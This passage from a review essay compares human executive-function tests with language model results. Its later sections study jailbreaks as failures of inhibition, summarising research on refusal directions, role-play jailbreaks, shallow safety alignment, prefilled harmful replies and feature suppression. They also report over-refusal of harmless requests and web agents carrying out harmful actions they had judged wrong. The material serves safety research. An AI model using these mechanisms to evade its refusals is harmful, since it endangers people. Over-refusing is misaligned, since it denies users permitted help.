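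Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most for n-back. When a model missed a true match, these heads had attended to the wrong place in only 16% of cases on 2-back, 7% on 3-back and 8% on 4-back. When a model accepted a lure, the heads had mostly attended to the lure, as heads that search for a repeated letter would. But the model's internal activations also contained information about position that it made little use of. A simple classifier that read these activations could tell lures from true matches almost perfectly, including 95% of the lures that the model had wrongly accepted on 2-back.

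To test the cause, Gong changed the models' internal processing and measured how well they told matches from non-matches. On the scale used, 0 is chance and the typical 4-back score was 0.91. Concentrating attention more added only about 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters added about 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and difficulty. The gain tended to be greater in larger models. The improvement from erasure is good evidence that the other letters cause many of the errors, but it is not a practical remedy because the experimenter has to know which letter to leave alone.

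Gong's results also help explain CogBattery's. On 2-back, Gong's models typically accepted 79% of lures next to the target position as matches but only 4% of other non-matching letters, far below the 33% that Hou and colleagues found in CogBattery. Gong gave each model three solved examples, showed it the correct answers to earlier items and corrected for any general preference for "match". Many of CogBattery's errors on ordinary letters may therefore have come from such a preference or from confusion about the task, but the errors on lures persist when these causes are largely removed.

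### Capacity, control or comprehension?

Limited storage is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Models that copy 50 digits perfectly make errors on sequences of 24 letters. Neither Wang and Sun nor Chattaraj and Raj found that models with longer context windows resisted interference better.

Misunderstanding the task explains some of the worst n-back scores, so researchers should rule it out before drawing conclusions about memory. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Gong checked whether each model's answers fit a different version of n-back better than the one it was given, and found this in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or harder.

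Weak control of interference best explains what remains. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion from different experiments in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. The models they tested held several items in overlapping form and did better when the researchers suppressed irrelevant content. They also trained a two-layer transformer to do their working memory tasks perfectly. The weakness therefore lies in what large models learn from ordinary text, not in a basic limit of transformers.

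Models may still have something like a capacity limit on how many items they can keep apart at once, as Llama 4 Maverick's collapse between two categories and 46 suggests. Attention may well spread too thin when hundreds of old values compete, but Gong's experiments went at most six letters back, and nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism is at work in those longer streams.

The results give executive function theory mixed support. As the theory predicts, old values intrude on models' answers, and these errors increase with load. But the theory also predicts that reminders will help, and telling models which values to ignore made little difference. This is evidence against weak goal maintenance as the cause. An agent that keeps a running record of account balances or file versions may therefore be more reliable if its software deletes outdated entries than if it labels them as outdated.

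## Do the tests measure the same ability in models as in people?

There is little evidence that the tests measure the same ability in models as in people. Even in people, psychologists still dispute the construct validity of inhibition tests, meaning how well they measure inhibition. Hou and colleagues gave 54 language models the 13 tests in CogBattery. Scores mostly followed general ability, and scores on tests of the same function agreed no better than scores on tests of different functions. If a Stroop score reflects only how a model handles colour words, a poor score is no reason to expect problems on other tasks.

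### Is inhibition a single ability in people?

People who do badly on the Stroop test are little or no more likely than others to do badly on the flanker test. If inhibition were one ability, the link should be stronger. In *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?*, Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues report that correlations between inhibition tests are low and often close to zero. When researchers extract a shared inhibition factor, one or two tests usually account for most of it.

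The evidence for a common ability is stronger for the other two functions. Different measures of shifting correlate substantially. Updating tests correlate too, though partly because they all require people to hold information as well as replace it.

The division into three functions has also changed since Miyake and colleagues proposed it in 2000. Friedman and Miyake later used a common factor that affects every test, plus separate factors for updating and shifting. With the common factor included, no variation was left for a separate inhibition factor to explain. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* reports that this result held in two independent samples.

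*Miyake Revisited* (Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues, 2026) describes two interpretations of the common factor. It may simply be inhibition, since most of the tests require people to ignore something, or it may be the ability to keep a goal active, which inhibition tests require most. The second interpretation fits the 1990 Stroop network, where keeping the instruction active was enough for the network to name the colour.

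Demeyer and colleagues' own results favour the older division. They gave nine tests to 247 young adults, and three related functions fitted the scores better than either a single function or the common-factor version, although the measures of fit were mixed. Even when the three-factor model fits, each factor explains a limited part of the variation in any one test. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports correlations of .40 to .71 between tests and their factors in Miyake and Friedman's work. Squared, these correlations mean that a factor accounts for between 16% and 50% of the variation in a test, and the rest is noise or specific to that test.

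*Should we stop thinking about inhibition?* (2018) gives more reason for scepticism. Young and older adults took 11 inhibition tests. A model with two factors, one for holding back habitual responses and one for ignoring distractions, fitted best but explained little of the variation in scores. Older adults did worse on the first factor and better on the second, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability that declines with age.

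A factor that does appear may also reflect something other than executive function. One paper argues this in its title, *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*. Perception also affects Stroop interference. In *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, Naber, Vedder and colleagues (2016) recorded how quickly 23 people's brains responded to words and colours shown separately, without any conflict to control. The difference in timing between words and colours explained at least 40% of the variation in their Stroop interference. The sample was small, but the result supports the earlier warning that a large interference effect need not mean weak control.

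### The reliability paradox

Part of the disagreement between tests is statistical. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that "reliable" has two meanings. An effect is reliable if it appears in nearly every experiment, as the Stroop effect does. A measure of individual differences is reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time they take the test:

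reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

If everyone shows nearly the same interference effect, the top of this fraction is small and a little random error can change how people rank. Experimenters want everyone to show the same effect, so the tests they have refined for decades tend to measure differences between people poorly.

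Across two studies, Hedge and colleagues gave about 100 students the same tests twice, three weeks apart. The Stroop interference effect in response times had reliabilities of .60 and .66, and the flanker effect .40 and .57. Go/no-go errors were more reliable, at .76 in both studies. In the first study, flanker response times had reliabilities of .74 on congruent trials and .66 on incongruent trials, compared with .40 for the difference between them.

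Subtraction lowers reliability because it removes much of what distinguishes people while the errors add up. When two scores vary by the same amount:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose response times on congruent and incongruent trials each have a reliability of .9 and correlate at .8. The difference between them then has a reliability of (.9 − .8) / (1 − .8) = .5. If each score has a variance of 1, of which .1 is error, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − (2 × .8) = .4. The two errors are independent, so they contribute .1 + .1 = .2, which is half of that variance.

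Real data can look much like this. In *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language*, congruent and incongruent Stroop times had reliabilities of .96 and .94, but their difference had a reliability of only .46. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, reliabilities were .91 to .93 for the separate times but only .02 to .25 for the various interference scores.

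Unreliable tests also hide real relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests each have a reliability of .6 and their true correlation is .5, the observed correlation will be about .3. Detecting it takes 84 people, compared with 29 if the tests were perfectly reliable.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, however. In Hedge and colleagues' data, the Stroop and flanker effects in response times correlated at .14, and correcting for unreliability raised this only to .25. The 11 tests in *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?* had good reliability but still correlated weakly. The slowdown from switching between tasks is also a difference score, yet Rey-Mermet and colleagues cite a median reliability of .82 for it. Better test design can also improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability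 paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a modified flanker test and a combined Stroop test that reliably distinguished people in under 100 trials.

Overall scores, which skip the subtraction, mix inhibition with everything else the test requires. In *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, average response times and error rates mostly correlated across tests, but the Stroop and flanker effects did not. People who are generally quick or careful will score well on many tests, whatever their level of inhibition. Researchers therefore have to choose between these overall scores and interference effects, which are noisy.

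### What changes when a test becomes text

Language models add a further difficulty because researchers have to alter the tests before a model can take them. The table lists four common changes, how each could make the results misleading, and how to control for it.

| Change | How it can create a deficit | How it can hide one | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | A model that answers directly cannot slow down on hard trials | Nothing pushes the model into a hasty response | Vary the amount of reasoning, and give people the untimed version |
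| History stays visible | The model may continue a pattern in its earlier answers | The model can look up what a person must remember | Replace the earlier answers, and let people see the history |
| Colour becomes a written label | The model may confuse the label with the word | The word may no longer be the stronger response | Ask for the word instead, and add trials with neutral words |
| Letters become tokens | The model may misidentify the middle letter | A token boundary may single out the target | Test the target alone, and vary the spacing |

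The clearest distortion in CogBattery arises because models can still see earlier parts of the test. In one memory test, people hear a list of 16 words and recall as many as they can, over five rounds. They recalled 7.2 words in the first round and about 1.5 more in each later round. Models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. The list stayed in their context window, so they had little room to improve, and the usual measure of learning would make them seem unable to learn.

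Letting people see the history of their moves, too, helps to show what a test demands of them. Haznitrama and colleagues used a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the full history. In one comparison, GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, but trouble reading the picture could also explain the jump. Under either explanation, a low score has a different cause in a model than in a person.

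Answer labels can be just as misleading. In CogBattery's wagering test, a model judged whether a string of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on its answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, judged 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low, which would suggest it couldn't tell when it was right. Hou and colleagues then relabelled the two bets A and B, and later swapped the letters. Thirty of the 51 models in this rerun picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven regularly changed letters to keep the same amount. Most of the constant betting therefore came from a preference for a label. A model could favour the word PRESS in a go/no-go test in the same way.

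The result also depends on how a model's confidence is measured. The confidence that models stated in words separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's confidence did (.57 against .71, on a scale where .5 is chance). But in the 41 models where Hou and colleagues could best compare the answers' probabilities, those probabilities scored .76, so the models had relevant information that was missing from their stated confidence.

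Converting text into tokens creates a problem of perception for models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls this conversion "flawed and lossy" and gives the example of models that miscount the r's in "strawberry". The same loss could make it hard for a model to find the middle letter of a flanker string.

Hou and colleagues also set a minimum standard for each test and repeated the comparison with only the models that met it. In a test of false memory, people mistook new words for studied ones much more often when the new words were related to the studied list. When all models were included, they seemed 29 percentage points less susceptible to this effect than people. Among the 21 models that could distinguish studied words from new ones, the difference was 6 points and could have been due to chance, so much of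 the apparent advantage had come from models that could not do the task. The standard is low, though. Of the 32 models that passed it on the n-back test, 19 scored below 60% when matches and non-matches counted equally.

### What the scores of 54 models have in common

These checks help with individual tests, but they do not show whether two tests measure the same ability. To investigate that, Hou and colleagues gave each model one score per test and looked for patterns across all 13 tests.

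The first analysis was a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained 39% of the variation and was closely related to model size, correlating at .80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Removing the effect of size from every score reduced the first component's share to 27%, so the tests also had something other than size in common.

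A second component separated models that did relatively well on the n-back and flanker tests from those that did relatively well on wagering and the word list. These four tests are supposed to measure four different kinds of ability. The pattern was unstable when Hou and colleagues resampled the model families, and adding the component did not reliably improve predictions.

Next they tested the psychologists' categories directly. The 13 tests covered five categories: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events or lists), social reasoning, and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). If working memory is a distinct ability in models, a model's scores on two working memory tests should help predict its score on a third, even after accounting for its general level of performance.

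Hou and colleagues left out one model family at a time, predicted its scores from the patterns in the others, and measured the error. Adding scores from tests that psychologists put in the same group reduced the error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. They then tried all 600,600 ways of dividing 13 tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of these did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping. Scores on tests in the same group also correlated slightly less, by .02 on average, than scores on tests in different groups.

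Noise does not explain this result. The reliability of the models' scores was between .87 and nearly 1 on every test except wagering, where it was .52. The models' scores were probably so much more reliable than those of Hedge and colleagues' students because reliability rises as the differences between test-takers grow relative to random error. The largest model had almost 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the differences between models were very large compared with random error. This range of sizes probably also helps to explain why general ability dominated the scores.

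A simulation showed that the method could have detected groups like those in people. Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores with groups about as strong as in one human sample. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of random groupings matched the true one. The 14.6% in the real data is therefore fairly good evidence against groups that strong. The interval around the 3.0% improvement is much weaker evidence, because the corresponding interval excluded zero in only 26 of the 100 sets.

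No human dataset covers all 13 tests, but 345 people had taken five of them. In people, correlations between tests in the same group were .16 higher than correlations between tests in different groups. In models, they were .02 lower. The interval for the difference between people and models ran from −.10 to .37, so this comparison does not establish that the two have different structures. Some pairs of tests did correlate noticeably differently in people and models. Digit span and n-back, both working memory tests, correlated at .32 in people but .08 in models. Digit span and Stroop correlated at .06 in a different sample of people and .44 in models.

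The main analysis is a limited test of inhibition because Hou and colleagues averaged accuracy across trial types for the Stroop and flanker tests. They did this because contrasts such as the interference effect tend to be less reliable and sometimes could not be computed. A model that reads well and follows instructions will score well on this measure even if conflict affects it strongly. In a second analysis, they used 12 narrower measures, including the interference effects. They found one shared dimension and again no reliable benefit from the psychologists' groups (−2.0%, with an interval from −5.1% to 0.5%).

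The results also cover a limited range of models. Hou and colleagues tested 54 models, and only three of them reasoned in writing. They tested no closed models, so the leading commercial systems were left out. Each model answered each question once, and some may have seen the test materials in training. Hou and colleagues add that these 13 tests cannot show that models lack the abilities being tested.

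### One general factor, or several abilities?

Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks, which did not include their own neuropsychological tests. This is more than CogBattery's 39%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tests and statistical methods all differed. Both analyses still point to a large general component in model scores.

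Haznitrama and colleagues' own benchmark, NeuroCognition, consists of card sorting, the box game and a set of visual and text puzzles. Across ten models, its average score correlated at .86 with an average of general benchmarks. The researchers treat this correlation as support for NeuroCognition but also maintain that the benchmark measures distinct abilities. The high correlation by itself makes the second claim harder to defend, because general ability could explain about three quarters of the variation in the average NeuroCognition score.

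The results for individual tests were less uniform. The picture puzzles correlated at .87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract reasoning, and at only .09 with the general average. A distinct ability should produce this pattern, but the result comes from only six models. The hard text version of card sorting correlated at just .24 with a task-switching benchmark across ten models, which could easily be due to chance.

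Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which test conditions were harder for people and for models. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched the human pattern about as well as one person's matched another's (correlations of .72 and .79, against a human median of .79). The other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative. The two strong matches make it more plausible that some leading models have difficulty with the tests for similar reasons to people, but similar difficulty can have different causes, as the box game shows.

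### The case for keeping the human categories

Burnell and colleagues argue that human psychology is still a good place to start. Their framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties, based on decades of research into human cognition. The executive functions faculty includes goal maintenance, planning, inhibition, flexibility, resolving conflicts and working memory. The categories describe what a system can do, not how it does it. A model that cannot hold back a habitual response when its goal requires it to do so has a weakness worth knowing about, whether or not its internal processes resemble human inhibition.

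This is a fair defence of the categories as a checklist. A driving test can combine parking, signalling and emergency stops even if skill at one is a poor predictor of skill at another, because drivers need all three. But a single score for executive functions needs more justification. If scores on the tests behind it do not correlate, a model's overall score will depend heavily on which tests the evaluator chose. We also know that drivers have to park and stop, whereas Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical tasks, and that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI.

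The proposed method would fix several problems in existing studies. Each faculty would have several tests in different formats, with private questions that models could not have seen in training. People would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools, which did not happen in CogBattery. Burnell and colleagues also want to evaluate whole systems, including their tools, but they accept that this can change what a test measures. A memory test becomes a search test if the system can look up the answer, much as a Stroop test becomes a programming test if the system can measure the colours with code.

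Google DeepMind also ran a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to produce the missing tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists executive functions among the five faculties for which tests were most lacking. The contest accepted entries from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and offered $200,000 in prizes, with results due on June 1.

### Do tests of the same function agree?

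The first part of the sixth prediction is that scores on different tests of the same function should correlate. They do in CogBattery, but scores on tests of different functions also correlate, and general ability is the simpler explanation for both results. The evidence therefore goes against this part of the prediction for open-weight models that answer directly. Nobody has yet collected enough comparable scores to tell whether it holds for the leading reasoning models.

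Inhibition tests do not agree well with each other in people either, so their disagreement in models weakens the comparison with people less than it might seem to. It is a bigger problem for developers who hope to learn from one quick test how well a model controls itself in general. A model's Stroop score is evidence about its performance on the Stroop test, and anyone who wants to know how it behaves in other situations has to check those separately.

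A better test of the prediction would compare many models of similar general ability, using interference effects from several tests with different formats. The tests would also have to be hard enough that the models' scores differ, because a correlation depends on those differences. The nine largest models in CogBattery, for example, all scored perfectly on the go/no-go test, so it can't be used to rank them. Such ties will become more common as models get stronger.

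## Is a jailbreak a failure of inhibition?

Some jailbreaks can reasonably be called failures of inhibition, because the model detects the harm in a request and answers it anyway. Others work because the model does not detect the harm, so nothing triggers inhibition. Refusal rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two, so the most useful evidence comes from studying the models' internals.

### The case for the analogy

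Answering is a language model's habitual response, since both ordinary text and instruction training encourage it. Refusal applies to only a small share of requests, so it has to override a far more practised response, much as naming the ink colour has to override reading the word in the Stroop test.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks, and one of them, competing objectives, fits the idea of a failure of inhibition. Competing objectives arise when a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. The model has learned both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a prompt that sets these against each other may make it more likely to answer.

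The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training does not extend to something the model can do, such as understand a rare language. This is a failure of recognition, not inhibition. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both causes and adds a third, lack of robustness, in which safety training covered a type of harmful request too thinly to hold up when the request is slightly changed. This also has more to do with gaps in training than with self-control.

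The idea of competing objectives doesn't perfectly match inhibition either, because it leaves open how the model settles the conflict. The model may be following a learned ranking of goals, such as one that puts helpfulness first when the user appears to be a doctor.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to inhibition. It found that some attention heads push a model to continue the text while others support refusal, and that one type of jailbreak depends on the competition between them. That competition is much like the one between pathways in the 1990 Stroop network.

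### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model's internal state is a vector that it updates from layer to layer, and a direction is a particular combination of the numbers in that vector. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, and add or remove it to see what changes.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. The direction may therefore be an inhibitory mechanism, but this depends on whether it represents the decision to decline a request or only the judgement that the request is harmful, and it could be either.

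In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal states at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token before the reply, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals had different effects by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it makes a model refuse when the request appears without the question. A model can therefore refuse a request that it does not judge harmful.

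Some jailbreaks showed the reverse pattern, reducing the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, as a failure of inhibition should. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found this in three families of models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured how far the model's internal states differed between the two. In successful role-play jailbreaks, the difference remained strong at the request but shrank where the reply begins. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusal, so these changes helped cause the failure.

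Recognising harm is evidently not enough to make a model refuse. The most direct evidence comes from *Knowing without Acting* (2026), which reports that after the attention heads that carry refusal were disabled, even a very large increase in the recognition signal did not make the model refuse.

Later work has also complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacked an ability. The directions for these sets differed, but adding any of them had a similar effect on behaviour, with a shared trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. Refusal may therefore have several parts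 inside a model but still look like one adjustable tendency in the model's behaviour.

### A decision made in the first few words

Inhibition in the Stroop test takes continuous effort because the person has to resist reading each new word. Refusal seems to work differently, at least in older models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training, and found that they differed mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a reply. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

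Those opening words have a large effect even without safety training. The Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Neither model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but both had learned from their training text that a reply that begins by declining seldom goes on to comply. After the first few words, habit can therefore sustain a refusal with little need for control.

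Habit can sustain compliance too. Once a reply contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue it rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to training. Training examples rarely show a reply that starts to give harmful information and then stops, and a model that always refuses at the outset is hardly ever penalised for what it would have done later. When they trained a model on examples that did change course, it resisted several common attacks better. Part of the weakness therefore comes from a gap in training rather than a fixed limit on control.

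*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often detect the harm while writing the harmful reply, even if the jailbreak hid it at first. The refusal signal can also return, but too late to change the course of the reply. In people, this would be a failure of reactive control, which starts only once a conflict has appeared.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to connect recognition with refusal, both before and during the reply. Across four types of jailbreak, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that a weak connection between recognition and refusal was part of the problem, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, which could account for some of the improvement.

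### When the jailbreak suppresses the refusal

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, October 2026) studied five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and found evidence that, in many cases, the jailbreak suppressed the internal signals on which refusal depended. This is the reverse of the simple version of the analogy, in which refusal suppresses the answer and a jailbreak overpowers the refusal.

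Swain and Dutta broke each model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable kind of content. Only about 1% of features are active on a given prompt. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other active features are suppressing it. The second case is easy to miss, since most tools for studying models measure only active features.

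The researchers first found features that refusal depends on. They switched off 50 candidates in each model, one at a time. Depending on the model, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer for 78% to 100% of the candidates. Switching off the most influential feature changed 82.5% of the refusals on which they tested it.

They then compared refused requests with reworded versions that succeeded as jailbreaks. In the jailbreaks, the features that their method ranked highest were typically suppressed two to four times as strongly by other features and were up to 80% less active. In Qwen3-8B, however, only six of the ten features examined were more suppressed and less active, while the other four became more active. In one Gemma model, the feature with the greatest influence on refusal was 16% more active in the jailbreaks.

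A further experiment kept the requests unchanged and strengthened the features that suppress the safety signal. At the highest setting, the safety features lost an average of 42% of their activity, and 29% of refusals turned into harmful answers. Strengthening random features from the same layers changed only 5% of refusals. Suppressing the safety signal can therefore cause a failure by itself.

This resembles losing a goal, as when an instruction fades in the 1990 network, more than failing to stop a strong habit. If jailbreaks remove support for refusal, weak goal maintenance may describe them better than weak inhibition does.

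The suppressed features might also help models recognise what kind of request they have received. In one Gemma model, the most influential features were specialised, and one responded to requests for confidential information. Suppressing such a feature could stop the model from recognising that kind of request. Swain and Dutta did not separately check whether the models still classified the reworded requests as harmful. They also kept rewording each request until it succeeded, so the comparison does not show whether failed attempts suppress the same features.

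Restoring a single feature or weakening its suppressors rarely brought refusal back, probably because refusal depends on several features at once. Overloading a model with extra material may also weaken refusal. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers indirect support for this, finding that added tokens can create new ways for refusal to change while the harmful meaning stays the same.

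### Weaker recognition or a higher threshold?

Most evaluations cannot look inside a model and have to work from its refusals. Signal detection theory is the standard way to get more out of such data. It assumes that an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it passes a threshold. Here, harmful requests are the signal and refusing is the report. The theory produces two numbers, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains in terms of the spread of the evidence. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the typical evidence for the two kinds of request, measured in units of that spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

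d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.645 and 5% becomes −1.645. A higher d′ means the model's refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, and a higher criterion means the model is less likely to refuse requests of either kind.

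Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29, and its criterion is 0. Then someone puts the same framing around both kinds of request, and refusals fall to 40% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows this result and what would have happened if only d′ or only the criterion had changed.

| Case | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Criterion |
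|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framing | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| With framing | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| Only the threshold rises | 40% | 0.02% | 3.29 | 1.90 |
| Only d′ falls | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |

The framing changed both numbers. It made the model more reluctant to refuse and made its refusals a worse guide to which requests were harmful. An evaluation that used only harmful requests would have recorded the drop from 95% to 40% but could not have separated these effects. Separating them also requires many harmless requests. With only 100, the model would refuse about one under the second row's conditions and probably none under the third's, and that difference is too small to rely on.

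A fall in d′ does not reliably indicate weaker recognition, nor does a higher criterion reliably indicate weaker inhibition. Suppose the model still regards 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones as harmful, exactly as before, but the framing blocks 58% of the refusals it would otherwise have made. It then refuses 40% of harmful requests and about 2% of harmless ones, and d′ drops to about 1.8 even though its ability to recognise harm has not changed.

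A higher criterion, which makes the model refuse less, is just as ambiguous. The tendency to answer may have become harder to suppress, the model may have learned to answer when a user's intent is unclear, or it may treat the framing as permission.

Instructions mostly affect the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.55 when the prompt emphasised answering and 0.30 when it emphasised refusing, and it was lower for every model in the second case. Making the prompts more explicit lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ at about 2.4. With that d′, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

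The three leading commercial models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each answered only 28 to 30 requests, so the results for the ten open models are much more reliable. Gupta and Tanwisuth also caution that their d′ describes how refusals separate the requests and does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm.

A model can get better at telling cases apart and still act more often when it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied the same measures to agents that should sometimes decline to act. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, discrimination (d′) rose from 1.37 to 1.78, but the criterion also rose, from 0.13 to 0.47. These values imply that GPT-5.5 held back in about 66% of the cases where it should have, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4.

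### Did the model know?

Refusal rates therefore need separate evidence that the model recognised the harm, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the model. *SEAM* (2026) did this with agents that operate websites, using tasks in which a fact about a person made an otherwise ordinary action harmful. The researchers showed each model the relevant screens and asked whether it should proceed or stop. When the same models did the tasks with written reasoning, they carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful actions. They had said "stop" to 81–89% of the harmful actions they took.

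Nobody was trying to jailbreak these agents, but they showed the gap between judgement and action that the inhibition account requires. However, a check made in advance can overstate what the model registers when it acts. At the final confirmation, agents said "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the important fact was in the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier. Many of these failures therefore look as if the agent was no longer considering the fact when it acted, rather than unable to resist an impulse.

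Internal signals avoid some of this difficulty because researchers can read them while the model is processing the jailbreak itself. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model designed to catch unsafe requests. In most of these cases, the model's internal state still indicated that the request was harmful.

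### When refusing is the habit

In the analogy, answering is the habitual response, but safety training can make refusing a habit. Models often decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for 17 open models on 1,319 such requests. One asked how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. With text alone, the rates ranged from 3.5% to 87.4%, depending on the model and whether its reasoning mode was on.

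A model that refuses 87.4% of these requests has little trouble holding back an answer, but it may have trouble holding back a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal states for wrongly refused requests tended to resemble those for harmless ones, so the models were refusing requests that they did not represent as harmful. The stronger response can change, as in the human experiments with colours and shapes. Alarming words in a request may favour refusal, while a friendly fictional scene may favour an answer.

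Five of the models could reason in writing before they answered. Long reasoning can reportedly weaken refusal, and all five did refuse fewer harmful requests with reasoning switched on, but they also refused far fewer harmless ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.6% to 92.7%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 81.4% to 40.9%. By the formulas above, its d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.7, and d′ also rose in the other four. The models refused less often overall but distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better, so the lower refusal rate alone misleadingly suggests a loss of control.

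Over-refusal also limits what developers can achieve by strengthening refusal. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, removing every way in which refusal can flip conflicts with keeping a model useful on harmless requests. Over-refusal can have serious consequences. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves, and a flat refusal may turn away someone who needs support.

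Developers have responded with "safe completions", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. This makes the comparison with inhibition less exact. The largest models in CogBattery made no errors on a go/no-go test, but that test allows only a response or none. A model that receives a doubtful request can also ask a question, leave out the dangerous part or suggest an alternative. Gupta and Tanwisuth's signal detection analysis counts all of these as failures to refuse, even when one of them is the best reply available.

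### Which jailbreaks fit?

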